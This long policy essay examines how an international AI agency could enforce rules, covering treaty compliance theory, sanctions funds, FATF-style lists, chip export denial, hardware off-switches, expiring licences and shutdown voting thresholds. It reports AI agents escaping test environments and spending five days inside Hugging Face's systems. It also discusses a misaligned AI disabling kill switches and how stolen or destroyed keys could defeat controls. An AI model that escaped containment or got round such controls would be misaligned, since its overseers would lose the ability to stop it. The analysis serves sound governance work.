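According to IPS Journal, a technical body assesses each country's record under the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention, and members approve the assessment by "consensus minus one". This means one country's objection can't block it. A similar rule could at least stop an accused state from blocking the finding against it.

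The founders of the UN also meant the Council to have troops. In Article 43 of the Charter, all members promised to make armed forces available to it through special agreements, which they were to negotiate "as soon as possible". The chiefs of staff of the five permanent members would direct these forces through a Military Staff Committee. Early UN records include draft principles on the force's size, readiness, location and command. But the Soviet Union wanted the five powers to contribute identical forces, while the others wanted each to contribute what suited it, and the talks stalled in 1947.

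No state has ever concluded an Article 43 agreement. The Council dropped the subject from its list of pending matters in 1997, according to the United Nations' record of its own practice. The committee of military chiefs still kept meeting. In one year in the early 1990s, it met 26 times and reported that it "remained prepared to carry out the functions assigned to it". Australia's delegate complained that the previous year's report had contained the same statement.

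When the UN Security Council wanted Iraq out of Kuwait in 1990, it authorised willing states to use their own armies. An AI agency that needed force would also have to rely on willing states. Governments would have to agree to give the agency its own troops, which they have declined to give the UN for keeping international peace since 1945.

### Do treaties need punishment?

Perhaps an agency could manage without much punishment. Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue in *On Compliance* that states generally intend to keep the treaties they sign. They do not claim to have proved this, because they think nobody can measure overall compliance. Iraq, for example, always respected the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia but invaded Iran and Kuwait, and there is no obvious way to score that record.

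They do give reasons to expect compliance. Officials have limited time, so they follow an agreed rule unless something prompts them to reconsider it. States need not sign treaties that conflict with their interests, and long negotiations also change how they see those interests. Governments feel bound by their promises and react strongly when others break theirs. If the Soviet Union had built a national missile defence without any treaty against it, the United States would have responded militarily or politically. Building one in breach of the 1972 treaty would have endangered cooperation on everything else.

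Chayes and Chayes argue that most treaty breaches are not deliberate. The treaty may be unclear, the government may lack the money or skill to carry it out, or economic and social changes may make it out of date. They recommend consultation, technical and financial help, and more openness. They regard sanctions as expensive, hard to organise and of doubtful effect.

Much of this applies to AI. Most countries have no institute that could test a frontier model, and fining them would not help them build one. OpenAI did not intend its agents to break into Hugging Face. Rules about "dangerous capabilities" would be at least as unclear as those in most treaties.

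Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that governments generally comply with treaties but dispute the reason. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the school orchestras. She counts the mistakes at concerts in her district and in another, finds few in either, and concludes that rehearsals make no difference. But the orchestras with fewer rehearsals may have chosen easier music. Similarly, governments that expect no enforcement may choose treaties that require little of them.

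They call a treaty "deep" if it requires states to act very differently from how they would have acted without it. In their model, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent and agree to lower them. Each gains when both comply, but gains more by cheating while the other complies, and this temptation grows faster than the benefit of the treaty as the cuts get larger. The only punishment is a return to high tariffs. Two periods of punishment are enough to deter cheating on a cut of 5 per cent, but even permanent punishment could not deter it on a cut larger than about 37 per cent.

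A simpler calculation illustrates what this could mean for AI. Suppose cooperation is worth 1 unit a year to a state, cheating brings a one-time gain, and the other states respond by ending cooperation for some years. At the 5 per cent interest rate that Downs and colleagues use, two years of lost cooperation would be worth about 1.85 units today, enough to deter cheating for a gain of 1.5. Deterring a gain of 10 takes 15 years of punishment. Even a permanent end to cooperation cannot deter a gain of 20, because the cheater loses only 19. A lasting lead in advanced AI could easily be worth 20 units to a government.

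*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes an AI agreement with this kind of punishment. States would use special chips to prove that they were keeping the rules, and if one stopped complying, the others probably would too. According to the paper itself, this would make the world more dangerous for everyone. Ronald Mitchell, a political scientist quoted by Downs and colleagues, had already objected that such retaliation also hurts the states that complied. A government may therefore doubt that the others would retaliate. Refusing to sell chips is a punishment that is easier to direct at the cheater alone.

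Downs and colleagues show that a good record of compliance with easy treaties is little evidence about hard ones, but they do not show that punishment would make hard ones work. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, is a rare demanding treaty with a good record, and it combines punishment with help. It bans trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty, and it pays poorer members to replace them. When Russia admitted in 1995 that it would miss its deadline, the other members restricted its exports and donors paid to close its factories. But giving up a lead in AI would be a much greater sacrifice for a country than replacing a refrigerant.

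A treaty can fail to solve a problem even when every member complies. Chayes and Chayes mention that the members of the whaling convention kept to its quotas, but whale numbers still crashed because the quotas were too high. A FLOP limit could fail in the same way if better training methods let developers build a growing number of dangerous models under the limit while every government kept the rule.

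Whether an international AI agency needs the power to punish depends on what it asks states to do. Help and clear rules would probably be enough to get states to report incidents and use common tests, because a government gains little by cheating on these. A limit on AI training would need penalties much larger than those that support most treaties.

### Who pays for the punishment?

Punishing an offender is expensive for the country that does it. If the Netherlands stops selling chip-making machines to an offender, a Dutch company loses the sales, while every other country benefits from the deterrence without paying for it. Each government would therefore prefer another to act. Article 50 of the UN Charter addresses this problem, but only by giving a state that suffers from enforcing sanctions the right to consult the Security Council.

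Karl Sigmund, Hannelore De Silva, Arne Traulsen and Christoph Hauert modelled this problem in *Social Learning Promotes Institutions for Governing the Commons* (2010). In their game, players may join a group project or stay out for a small, safe income. Those who join can contribute or cheat. Contributors can punish cheats individually, paying each time, or they can pay into a fund for punishing cheats, which they must do before the project starts. Over many rounds, players mostly copy whoever is earning more and occasionally try something else at random.

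Suppose five players join and each contribution of 1 turns into 3, which the other four players share equally. If all five contribute, each receives 3 and is 2 ahead. A player who also pays 0.7 into the fund is only 1.3 ahead, so contributors who don't pay into the fund do better, and the fund collapses. Now suppose the fund also fines each player who doesn't pay into it 0.7 for every player who does. If four players pay, the fifth is fined 2.8 and ends up 0.8 worse off than at the start, so paying is much better.

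In the simulations, individual punishment prevailed when players punished only cheats, because it costs nothing as long as nobody cheats. When they also punished those who left the punishing to others, the fund prevailed and was stable. Players can see from the start who has not paid into a fund, but they cannot tell who would refuse to punish individually until someone cheats. The fund's disadvantage is that players have to pay for it even when nobody cheats.

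Applying the model to states requires caution. It assumes many equal players, whereas a few states do nearly all frontier AI development, and at least two of them may be too strong for anyone to fine. In the model, cooperation also depended on players being able to stay out of the project safely, but a country that stays out of an AI treaty is still exposed to other countries' AI. The model also simulates learning by imitation and does not record how governments behave. But the idea that a system of punishment needs a penalty for members that refuse to take part in it still applies to states.

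An agency could run a fund of this sort without punishing anyone itself. If refusing to supply an offender cost the exporting countries €6 billion a year, 20 members could cover the loss by paying €300 million each. A member that did not pay, or whose companies kept selling to the offender, would lose its own access to chips.

### Fines on companies: the European Commission

Companies are easier to punish than states. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also demand documents, test models itself or through experts, and restrict a model or order it off the European market. The company can appeal to the EU's Court of Justice, whereas Anthropic did not get a hearing before the American directive of June 2026.

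Losing access to the EU market would usually be a more serious threat than a fine. A company with an annual turnover of €50 billion faces a fine of at most €1.5 billion. If it thinks the chance of a fine is one in two, the expected cost is at most €750 million, which it might accept to stay ahead of its competitors. But if a fifth of its sales are in the EU, exclusion would cost it €10 billion a year in sales.

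The Commission may soon use these powers against OpenAI and Anthropic. It plans to open formal investigations of both, possibly in December 2026, according to a Bloomberg report of 4 December relayed by Reuters. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in October that the Commission had asked both companies how they test and contain their models. It also reported that some lawyers think the law's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the EU cannot punish a company for losing control of a model in the laboratory, although it can punish one for selling a dangerous model. A treaty could avoid this gap by covering models from the start of training.

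The Commission can act without Washington's consent because American companies want to sell in Europe, but it still has to consider how Washington will react. When it fined Google €2.95 billion over online advertising in September 2025, Trump threatened trade retaliation.

An international agency could not simply copy the Commission, which is backed by courts and by national authorities that collect its fines. The EU can even punish its member states. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ordered Hungary to pay €200 million, plus €1 million a day, for ignoring a ruling on asylum. When Hungary did not pay, the Commission deducted the money from its EU funds. An international agency could collect fines this way only from members it funded.

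Other countries could use their markets in the same way without an agency that imposes fines. *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr for countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members to require pre-release testing and independent audits for access to their combined markets. A company would find it much harder to give up all of those markets than any one of them. Such conditions would have little effect on a government that builds AI only for its own use.

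### The lists of the Financial Action Task Force

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has only indirect power over states and none over banks. It assesses whether each country's laws and regulators are stopping money laundering and the financing of terrorism. Officials from other countries do much of this work, and visit to question ministries and regulators. Countries with serious weaknesses go on a "grey list" and must agree an improvement plan. The worst go on a "black list", and FATF members must then make their banks examine transactions with those countries more closely.

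Banks often go further than the rules require and stop doing business there, because a bank that mishandles a risky customer may have to pay billions in fines and could lose its access to dollars. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper that grey-listing reduces the flow of foreign capital into a country by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP.

This is close to the arrangement that worked in the model. National regulators fine banks that ignore the lists, and a country whose regulators don't fine them risks a bad assessment itself. Each participant therefore has a reason to punish, even if it would rather leave that to others.

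*I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing* (Wagman, 2026) recommends financial regulation rather than nuclear arms control as the model for governing AI, because advanced AI, like banking, belongs to competing private companies that operate across borders. Wagman, who once chaired FATF's risk group, wants independent experts to judge companies and states by results, since rules about technical methods would be out of date within months. Those that comply would get market access and cooperation, while the others would face gradually harsher consequences. She thinks an understanding between the United States and China is essential and that a larger group such as the G20 would have to reinforce it.

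FATF's record with powerful countries is much less encouraging. In 2016 its assessors gave the United States the lowest grade for its rules on finding out who really owns a company, but FATF did not list it. Members suspended Russia in 2023 over the invasion of Ukraine. Ukraine repeatedly asked them to put Russia on the black list as well, but at the end of 2025 the list included only North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. FATF can put great pressure on countries that need foreign banks, but it has never tried to cut off a country whose business those banks need.

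### Refusing to sell chips

Belfield proposes a similar penalty for AI, a "Secure Chips Agreement". An international agency would judge whether each country was regulating frontier AI properly, and members would not sell large quantities of the most advanced chips to countries that failed until they complied. He takes the idea from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members may export nuclear material and equipment only under IAEA safeguards. Countries would also have a selfish reason to join the agreement, because they would not want a "compute haven", the AI equivalent of a tax haven, to undercut their own companies.

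The chip supply chain is unusually well suited to this kind of enforcement. Belfield notes that each type of sensitive nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in chip production are each controlled by a single company. Those companies are mostly in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so a few governments could enforce the agreement. It would also affect little ordinary trade, because only about one chip in 400,000 is among the most advanced AI chips.

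The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would give an international body more control. Members could sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment only if that body authorised and tracked the sale, and it would normally refuse sales to countries outside the treaty. The agency would hold a key to the chip trade without owning any chips, but the exporting governments would still control the customs officers. Scher and Thiergart, who discuss a similar licence, think it would be difficult to keep such a system working if a member later decided to break it.

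The export controls that the United States introduced in October 2022 give some idea of what denial can achieve. They have made advanced chips harder for China to get but have not stopped it from building strong models. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, points to DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that rivalled leading American systems. He also describes a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips, which could complete the 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP training run from the first section in about 170 days.

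Gomes argues that restrictions without a supervised alternative also move AI work where nobody can observe it, for example onto smuggled hardware or to cloud providers beyond the reach of Western rules. He concludes that such restrictions may make AI less visible without making it proportionally safer. This is a good reason to offer a legal supply of chips to countries that accept inspection, as Belfield's agreement would. It is a weaker reason to supply chips to a country that has refused inspection, because its work would be hidden anyway.

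Refusing to sell chips also works slowly, because the offender keeps the chips it has and they take years to become outdated. The threat of refusal can therefore deter a government that plans to compete for many years, but stopping a training run that has already started would require a way to disable the chips remotely (see "Control of chips and off-switches").

### Trager's standards body without inspectors

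In Foreign Affairs on 3 December 2026, Robert Trager, who co-directs Oxford's AI governance group, combined the list and the embargo (Trager, 2026). He sees little hope of a binding treaty on the pace of AI development for now, because the United States and China distrust each other too much. Instead, he wants an international body that sets safety standards and judges whether governments have put them into law. It would not send inspectors to companies.

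The standards might require a country to forbid models that pose serious biological dangers, make its developers accept outside testing, and let AI build its successors only under strict supervision, with a way to halt the process. Because laws are public, the body could check without on-site inspections whether, for example, the United States requires companies to report incidents. It would also receive data from the firms that supply developers with computing power, and some information directly from leading developers.

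Countries that met the standards would get a certificate. Members could refuse to buy AI products whose supply chain ran through uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries chips, cloud services or the best models. The Netherlands could withhold its lithography machines, Germany its precision optics, South Korea its memory chips, and Japan and Taiwan the materials for chip-making. An earlier version of the plan by Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023) suggested that a country might have to apply these import and export rules to get its own certificate. That would penalize countries for not punishing others, and the fund in the 2010 model depended on such a penalty.

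Speed is the plan's main attraction. FATF began in 1989 without a treaty, through a short paragraph in a G7 summit declaration. It grew from 16 members to 40, and about 200 countries and territories have committed themselves to its standards. FATF adopted rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001. Trager thinks governments could set up an AI body within months and add stronger measures later.

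Trager also expects Washington and Beijing to join, particularly if their trading partners do. That looks optimistic. The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* concluded from the September summit that neither power intends to slow down. The United States has also abandoned a similar arrangement. The former OECD official wrote in IPS Journal that the OECD's 2021 deal on a 15 per cent minimum corporate tax unravelled after Trump withdrew from it. In Trager's favour, OpenAI's chief executive has asked for common standards, and American developers that want foreign customers would have a reason to press Washington to join.

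The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* argues that states will not restrain a technology they associate with survival and military advantage. The paper is arguing against a coordinated slowdown, which is more than Trager asks for, but his standards would face a similar problem. Standards light enough for both powers to accept might require little that the two were not already doing. A strict rule on AI that builds its own successors would require much more, and the governments closest to building such AI would have the most reason to reject it.

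Reading a country's laws is also a weak check on what happens in its laboratories. A government could pass a perfect law but exempt its own military project, or fail to enforce it. Even FATF sends assessors to see whether a country's laws work in practice. Data from suppliers of computing power would help with developers that rent their machines, but Google trains its models in its own data centres, so it is both supplier and developer. Trager's body would need at least occasional inspections to know whether a certificate was accurate.

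The embargo would be least useful against the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips that American companies design and relies on the United States for its defence, so it is very unlikely to stop supplying those companies because an international body has withheld a certificate. China already faces export controls on the best chips, so it has less to lose. A certificate would be more useful to China as a reward that reopened the trade, but the United States would have to agree. The plan would probably work best on countries that want to use weak rules to attract AI companies, and governments could start applying it to them without waiting for the United States or China.

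## Control of chips and off-switches

An embargo would probably not stop a country already 30 days into a forbidden 90-day training run. Some researchers therefore want enforcement to act on the chips themselves, so that a violation stops even if the government responsible refuses to cooperate. States could gather chips at monitored sites, fit them with licences that expire unless renewed, or keep a way to shut them down remotely. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations' Scientific Advisory Board, describes computing hardware as a possible means to monitor, regulate and control frontier AI.

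### Cutting the power

The simplest off-switch is the power supply. Scher and Thiergart note that a data centre without electricity cannot train anything, and that outsiders could confirm the power is off from the site's power draw or perhaps with thermal imaging. If only the AI chips lose power, inspectors or cameras can check that too. Cloud companies can cut off a customer by suspending an account, as they already do routinely.

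Both methods work only if the operator obeys or an inspector reaches the switch before the host government's soldiers stop them. Other states also need to know where the chips are, which is the main reason for gathering them in a few declared places.

Response times could help verify a chip's location. A trusted server sends the chip a request that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the signal goes there and back within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be less than 1,500 kilometres away. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that several dozen servers could do this for less than $1 million over several years. A stricter version, region locking, disables any chip whose location cannot be verified.

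### Licences that run out

A shutdown command cannot reach a chip in a shielded building with no internet connection. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) instead proposes a dead man's switch, which stops the chip unless it keeps receiving permission to run. Each chip would contain thousands of tiny circuits called security blocks, each controlling an essential function such as addition or routing data.

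To get permission, a block generates a random number and sends it to the licensing authority through the chip's owner. The authority signs the number with a secret key and returns it as a licence. The block checks the signature and adds a fixed number of operations to its allowance. Each operation uses up part of the allowance, and the block stops working when none is left. Each licence works for only one random number, so the owner cannot reuse it. A thief would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Even 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5 per cent of an Nvidia H100.

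*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more flexible design, in which each AI chip is sealed in a box with a "guarantee processor" that can read everything entering or leaving the chip. This processor could enforce detailed rules, for example by stopping a training run if the model fails a safety test. The power to change the rules could belong to anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states. A chip that missed a regular update, perhaps every three months, would stop working. Opening the box would erase its secret keys and could also destroy the chip.

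Petrie suggests licences that last several days, so that engineers have time to repair a broken connection before the chips stop, but longer licences also delay a deliberate shutdown. With three-day licences, an authority that discovered the forbidden training run on day 30 could end it by about day 33. That is much faster than an embargo, but it may be too slow for an AI system that is already out of control. OpenAI's agents spent five days inside Hugging Face's systems, and a three-day licence renewed just before the break-in would have let their chips keep running for the first three.

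A complete stop may also be more than the situation needs. One scheme would cut a chip to 1 per cent of its normal speed when its licence expired. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) argues for continuous control, in which chips normally run AI at full speed and slow down only when necessary. The control would be built into the hardware, where the AI model could not interfere with it. At a tenth of full speed, the last 60 days of a training run would take 600 days. Governments would have time to examine the evidence, and the developer would lose only time if the alarm proved false. But slowing chips that serve customers to a tenth of their speed would be close to an outage.

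### What exists in 2026

| Method | Stage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting power at a known site | Usable now | Somebody on site has to do it |
| Suspending a cloud account | Usable now | Does not affect developers with their own chips |
| Checking location by signal delay | Needs engineering but no basic research | Shows where a chip is, but not what it is doing |
| Licences enforced inside the chip | Designs without a working prototype | Existing chips do not have the circuits |
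| Guarantee processor in a sealed box | Concept, with some parts available | Has to withstand attack by a state |
| Training runs that need several governments' approval | No prototype | No agreed procedure if one government does not reply |

Some of the necessary technology is already on sale. Nvidia's H100 has secret keys built in at the factory and can check that its basic software is genuine. Intel has sold processors with features that customers unlock by buying a licence. But neither company designed these functions to withstand a government that owns the chip and has a good laboratory. Petrie is mainly concerned with a secret private project with about $1 billion, and he treats resistance to an openly hostile state as a more ambitious goal. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of their sealed box is feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security.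 *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* recommends working on simpler licences alongside the sealed box.

Deploying these controls would take years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then another four years before enough of the world's chips had the new features. If development had started at the end of 2026, that point would come between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty of November 2025, suggests that adding controls to old chips might take only one or two years if inspectors already knew where the chips were.

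The draft treaty notes that the danger from uncontrolled chips depends on how many there are. Gomes expects their share of the total to fall as new chips replace old ones. If the world's stock doubled every year and every new chip had an off-switch, old chips would make up only an eighth of the stock after three years, but their number would have hardly changed. Ten thousand of them would still be enough for the 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP training run described in the first section.

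A country that makes its own chips could also leave the switches out. China has a growing chip industry and is already suspicious of foreign controls. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged tracking and remote-shutdown features in the H20 chip, and Nvidia denied that its chips had a kill switch. Any treaty requiring kill switches would need inspectors in Chinese and Taiwanese factories, and each side would want to examine the other's design.

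### A council that builds no AI

Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote the draft treaty. They want to halt progress towards superintelligence until it is safe to continue, which they think could take decades. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a thirtieth of the example above. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and developers could use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. Further training of existing models would have a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP.

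Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be at a declared site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They could perform 10²² FLOP in a week but would need two years to perform 10²⁴, so the limit would not affect hobbyists and would make secret training slow. Owners would keep their chips. Large data centres could stay where they were, but owners of smaller groups might have to move them to a monitored site and use them remotely. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice, and a broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified that it had been destroyed.

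A Coalition Technical Body would run the system. It could test models, pause training runs and, in an emergency, tighten the limits for up to 30 days, but it would not build AI. If it could not verify how chips were being used, their operator would have to turn them off. An Executive Council would sit above it, with only the United States and China as members at first. Both would have to agree on every new measure, and either could veto the technical body's decisions.

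The effect of a veto depends on what happens when the council does nothing. A medium-sized training run needs approval from both the United States and China, so either can stop it. The draft also lets the technical body require a means for the council to disable chips remotely, but a council that acts only by consensus could not disable either country's chips if that country objected. Surprise inspections also need the council's consent, so either country could block those too. The council could therefore use the off-switch effectively against a third country, but hardly at all against the two countries with the most advanced AI.

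The draft relies on two other threats for that case. After trying milder measures where time allows, any member could sabotage, seize or attack the offender's AI facilities, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. This resembles the mutual threats of sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe, with a treaty to limit them. A country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and first remove or disable its large groups of chips. But a government leaving to build superintelligence would have little reason to comply.

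The commentary on the draft treaty mentions stronger options that the treaty itself does not require. The United States and China could install off-switches in each other's data centres, or several countries could share the power to renew chip licences. Shared licences would solve the veto problem better than a shutdown order, because a chip would stop working if any one country withheld consent. They would also let either superpower halt the other's AI industry over an unrelated dispute, which is probably why neither would accept them now.

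### An agency that controls most of the chips

A 2026 proposal would give an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources (IOCCR) control of most of the world's frontier compute. Members would first place existing large data centres under its supervision and then gradually merge them into a few secure sites. The IOCCR would coordinate the development of advanced AI at those sites, and nobody could do AI research using more than a set amount of computing power anywhere else. The limit would fall as training methods improved.

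Members would use the organisation's AI for approved purposes, and their use would be monitored. The organisation could punish a member by cutting off its access to the most advanced models, then to all advanced models, and finally to computing power. Each step would need more votes than the last. The organisation itself would use advanced AI for only a few purposes, such as making AI safer and defending against attacks. Later, countries would regain control of more of the chips, perhaps under quotas based on population and need.

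Under the proposal, the members would hold the off-switches, and a share of them, for example about 30 per cent, could shut down a data centre without the organisation's consent. This is supposed to prevent a majority from protecting a dangerous project and to give small countries some power over large ones. If the switches failed, any country with the means could bomb the site, so the organisation would build its data centres far from cities.

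| | Draft treaty of November 2025 | IOCCR |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls the chips? | Their owners, under monitoring | Mostly the organisation |
| Who may build more advanced AI? | Nobody, until the halt ends | Developers at supervised sites |
| Who can order a remote shutdown? | The United States and China together | About 30 per cent of members |
| Last resort | Sabotage or attack by any member | Attack by any member able to carry one out |

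The organisation's government is modelled on the European Coal and Steel Community, which put the coal and steel industries of six countries under a common authority after the Second World War. Its institutions began work in August 1952, 27 months after France proposed it. That speed is encouraging, but no member had a lead in coal or steel comparable to the American lead in AI. The IOCCR would ask the United States to place most of its AI computing power under a body that lets a minority of foreign governments use the off-switches. Intelsat for AGI also includes off-switches, but it at least gives the United States most of the votes.

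If a host government seized a data centre, the IOCCR's access rules would become irrelevant. Control would then depend on off-switches that nobody has yet built, or on missile strikes, which few governments would launch against a site in a nuclear-armed country. The shutdown rule is more useful than the rest of the proposal because a less ambitious agency could adopt it too.

### How many states should it take?

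A low threshold makes it easier to stop a real danger, and also easier to stop a harmless project by mistake. Suppose that 20 states vote independently, that each votes for a shutdown with probability *p*, and that *k* votes are enough. The chance of a shutdown is

P = Σ C(20, *i*) × *p*ⁱ × (1 − *p*)²⁰⁻ⁱ, for *i* from *k* to 20,

where C(20, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* states out of 20. The table assumes that each state would act on a real danger with probability 0.4 and on a false alarm with probability 0.05. These figures are only an illustration.

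| Votes needed | Chance of stopping a real danger | Chance of a mistaken shutdown | States needed to block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost 100% | 64% | 20 |
| 3 | 99.6% | 8% | 18 |
| 6 | 87% | 3 in 10,000 | 15 |
| 8 | 58% | 3 in a million | 13 |
| 11 | 13% | Less than 1 in a billion | 10 |

A threshold of six votes, or 30 per cent, looks like a good compromise. A simple majority would almost never act on a false alarm, but it would miss a real danger seven times out of eight.

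However, governments do not vote independently. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* describes how developing countries pushed for bloc voting in the 1960s and 1970s. If six of the 20 states are allies that share intelligence and always vote together, one mistake by the bloc provides all six votes needed for a shutdown. The chance of a mistaken shutdown rises to about 5 per cent, about 150 times what it was. After 14 false alarms, at least one mistaken shutdown would be more likely than not. The chance of stopping a real danger also falls, from 87 to 71 per cent, because the six no longer judge the evidence separately. The allies could also use their votes to cripple a rival's AI industry at any time.

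One remedy is to count no more than three votes from any alliance. The bloc would then need three votes from the other 14 states. In this example, the chance of a mistaken shutdown would fall to about 15 in 10,000, while the chance of stopping a real danger would hardly change, at 69 per cent. Baker and colleagues likewise suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement through verification equipment. It is hard to decide which countries count as allies, since those that cooperate on defence may compete in AI.

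A limit on bloc votes does not help if all the governments rely on the same false evidence. If twenty governments read one forged report from the agency, they may all make the same mistake, and even a threshold of 11 would give little protection. The states that hold the switches would need their own sources of information, or at least inspectors from more than one institution.

The overview also describes the trade-offs in existing voting rules. Security organisations often require unanimity, which slows decisions but makes states more willing to join because others can't easily exploit them. Most UN agencies decide by majority, which is quicker but makes countries that expect to lose votes reluctant to join. A 30 per cent rule would be quicker still but would give a country under suspicion even less protection. Countries would find this rule easier to accept if the switch only slowed the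 chips temporarily.

### Theft, sabotage and failure

The keys are an obvious target. Someone who stole the licensing key in Petrie's design could issue unlimited licences, and the authority could not replace the key on existing chips, because the matching public key is part of their circuitry. Petrie would therefore use different keys for different batches of chips and require several parties to sign. Someone who destroyed every copy of a key would permanently disable the chips that depended on it. Backups reduce that danger but make theft easier.

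Dividing the key among countries involves a similar trade-off, because a low threshold for stopping a dangerous project also makes sabotage easier. If any six of 20 states can stop the chips by refusing to renew the chips' licences, a renewal needs 15 signatures. A thief would have to steal 15 keys to run the chips illegally, but a saboteur could stop them all for good by destroying only six keys and their backups.

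The licensing service could fail. Petrie's calculations include a case with a million chips, each with 1,000 security blocks that each need two licences a day. The service would have to issue two billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second. An outage that lasted longer than the licences would stop every chip that depended on the service, even if nobody had attacked the service. Compulsory updates have the same weakness. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and hospitals in several countries postponed operations.

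An AI system might also attack the switch. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open problem how to prevent a misaligned AI, one with goals its developers did not intend, from shutting down other AI activities. If the systems that defend computer networks ran on the same kind of chip, an attacker could first use the switch to disable those defenses. Separate keys for each site would limit the damage but slow a general shutdown.

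### Hospitals and other bystanders

A data centre may train an AI model in one room and store patients' records in another. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* criticises kill switches for disrupting unrelated work like this. Scher and Thiergart recommend keeping AI chips away from other important computing. The draft treaty calls on its members to try to do so, but notes that companies often put the two together and that separating them may not be worth the inconvenience.

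Separation does not help a hospital that uses AI to read scans. Petrie and colleagues list "irrevocably allowed workloads" as a possible rule for their guarantee processor, which would protect some uses from later bans. But the processor would have to distinguish a genuine medical model from a forbidden one disguised as medical. It would be simpler to let hospitals run essential models on their own small groups of chips. The draft treaty would not require a group no more powerful than 16 H100s to be at a monitored site.

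Harm to bystanders also makes the switch a weaker threat, because governments will hesitate to use it. Let *H* be the harm that a shutdown prevents if the danger is real, and *C* the harm it does if the alarm is false. If *q* is the chance that the danger is real, a shutdown is worthwhile when *q* × *H* is greater than (1 − *q*) × *C*, which means when *q* is greater than *C*/(*C* + *H*). With *H* = 20 and *C* = 1, governments should act once they think the danger is about 5 per cent likely. If a false alarm would close hospitals and *C* is 10, they should wait until the danger is 33 per cent likely, by which time it may be too late.

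A two-step rule would reduce that problem. Six of the 20 states could slow the chips for three days, after which the chips would return to full speed unless 11 states voted to continue. The bloc of six allies could still cause a short disruption, but if the other states remained as unlikely to be fooled as before, the chance of a mistake leading to a longer slowdown would be only about 2 in 100,000. However, the slowdown would also need 11 votes to continue when the danger was real. If states voted independently and inspectors found evidence that raised each state's chance of acting from 0.4 to 0.7, at least 11 would vote to continue 95 per cent of the time. Without new evidence, this would happen 13 per cent of the time, so the rule would be of little use unless inspectors could enter the site during those three days.

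## The danger of concentrated power

If six governments wrongly slowed the world's AI chips for three days, the harm would be limited. An agency that ran most of those chips, or could stop everyone else's, could do far more harm, which is why many people oppose creating one. They make four claims: control of most advanced compute would bring decisive economic and military power, an agency with that power could escape its members' control, somebody is likely enough to capture or abuse the agency for the danger to matter, and the harm might be permanent. The four claims would not all apply to any agency that governments have proposed so far, but they might all apply to an exclusive project.

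### From chips to dominance

MacAskill and his colleague Rose Hadshar argue for the first claim in Forethought's *AGI and World Government*. They think that if AGI quickly led to superintelligence, the project that built it might automate more than 99 per cent of the economy, raise an army very fast and disarm other powers without bloodshed. They call this scenario speculative. It depends on how fast AI progress becomes, how long the fast period lasts, and whether the project can manage without outside suppliers.

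The faster AI improves, the more a lead is worth. Suppose a project is six months ahead of its nearest rival. If training methods become four times as efficient each year, the project gets twice as much out of every chip as the rival does. In MacAskill's example of an extreme leap, the gain is 100,000 times in one year, and the same six-month lead would let the project get about 300 times as much out of every chip. An advantage that large might decide a war, whereas a twofold one is a commercial advantage.

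How much of this applies to an agency depends on what it owns. The table uses the earlier assumption that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

| What the agency owns | Chips | FLOP in 90 days | Share of a 200,000-chip developer's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers for retraining and secret tests | 200 | 6 × 10²³ | 0.1% |
| Computers for a full testing programme | 1,000 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 0.5% |
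| A large cluster for checking training runs | 10,000 | 3 × 10²⁵ | 5% |
| An exclusive project | 200,000 | 6 × 10²⁶ | 100% |

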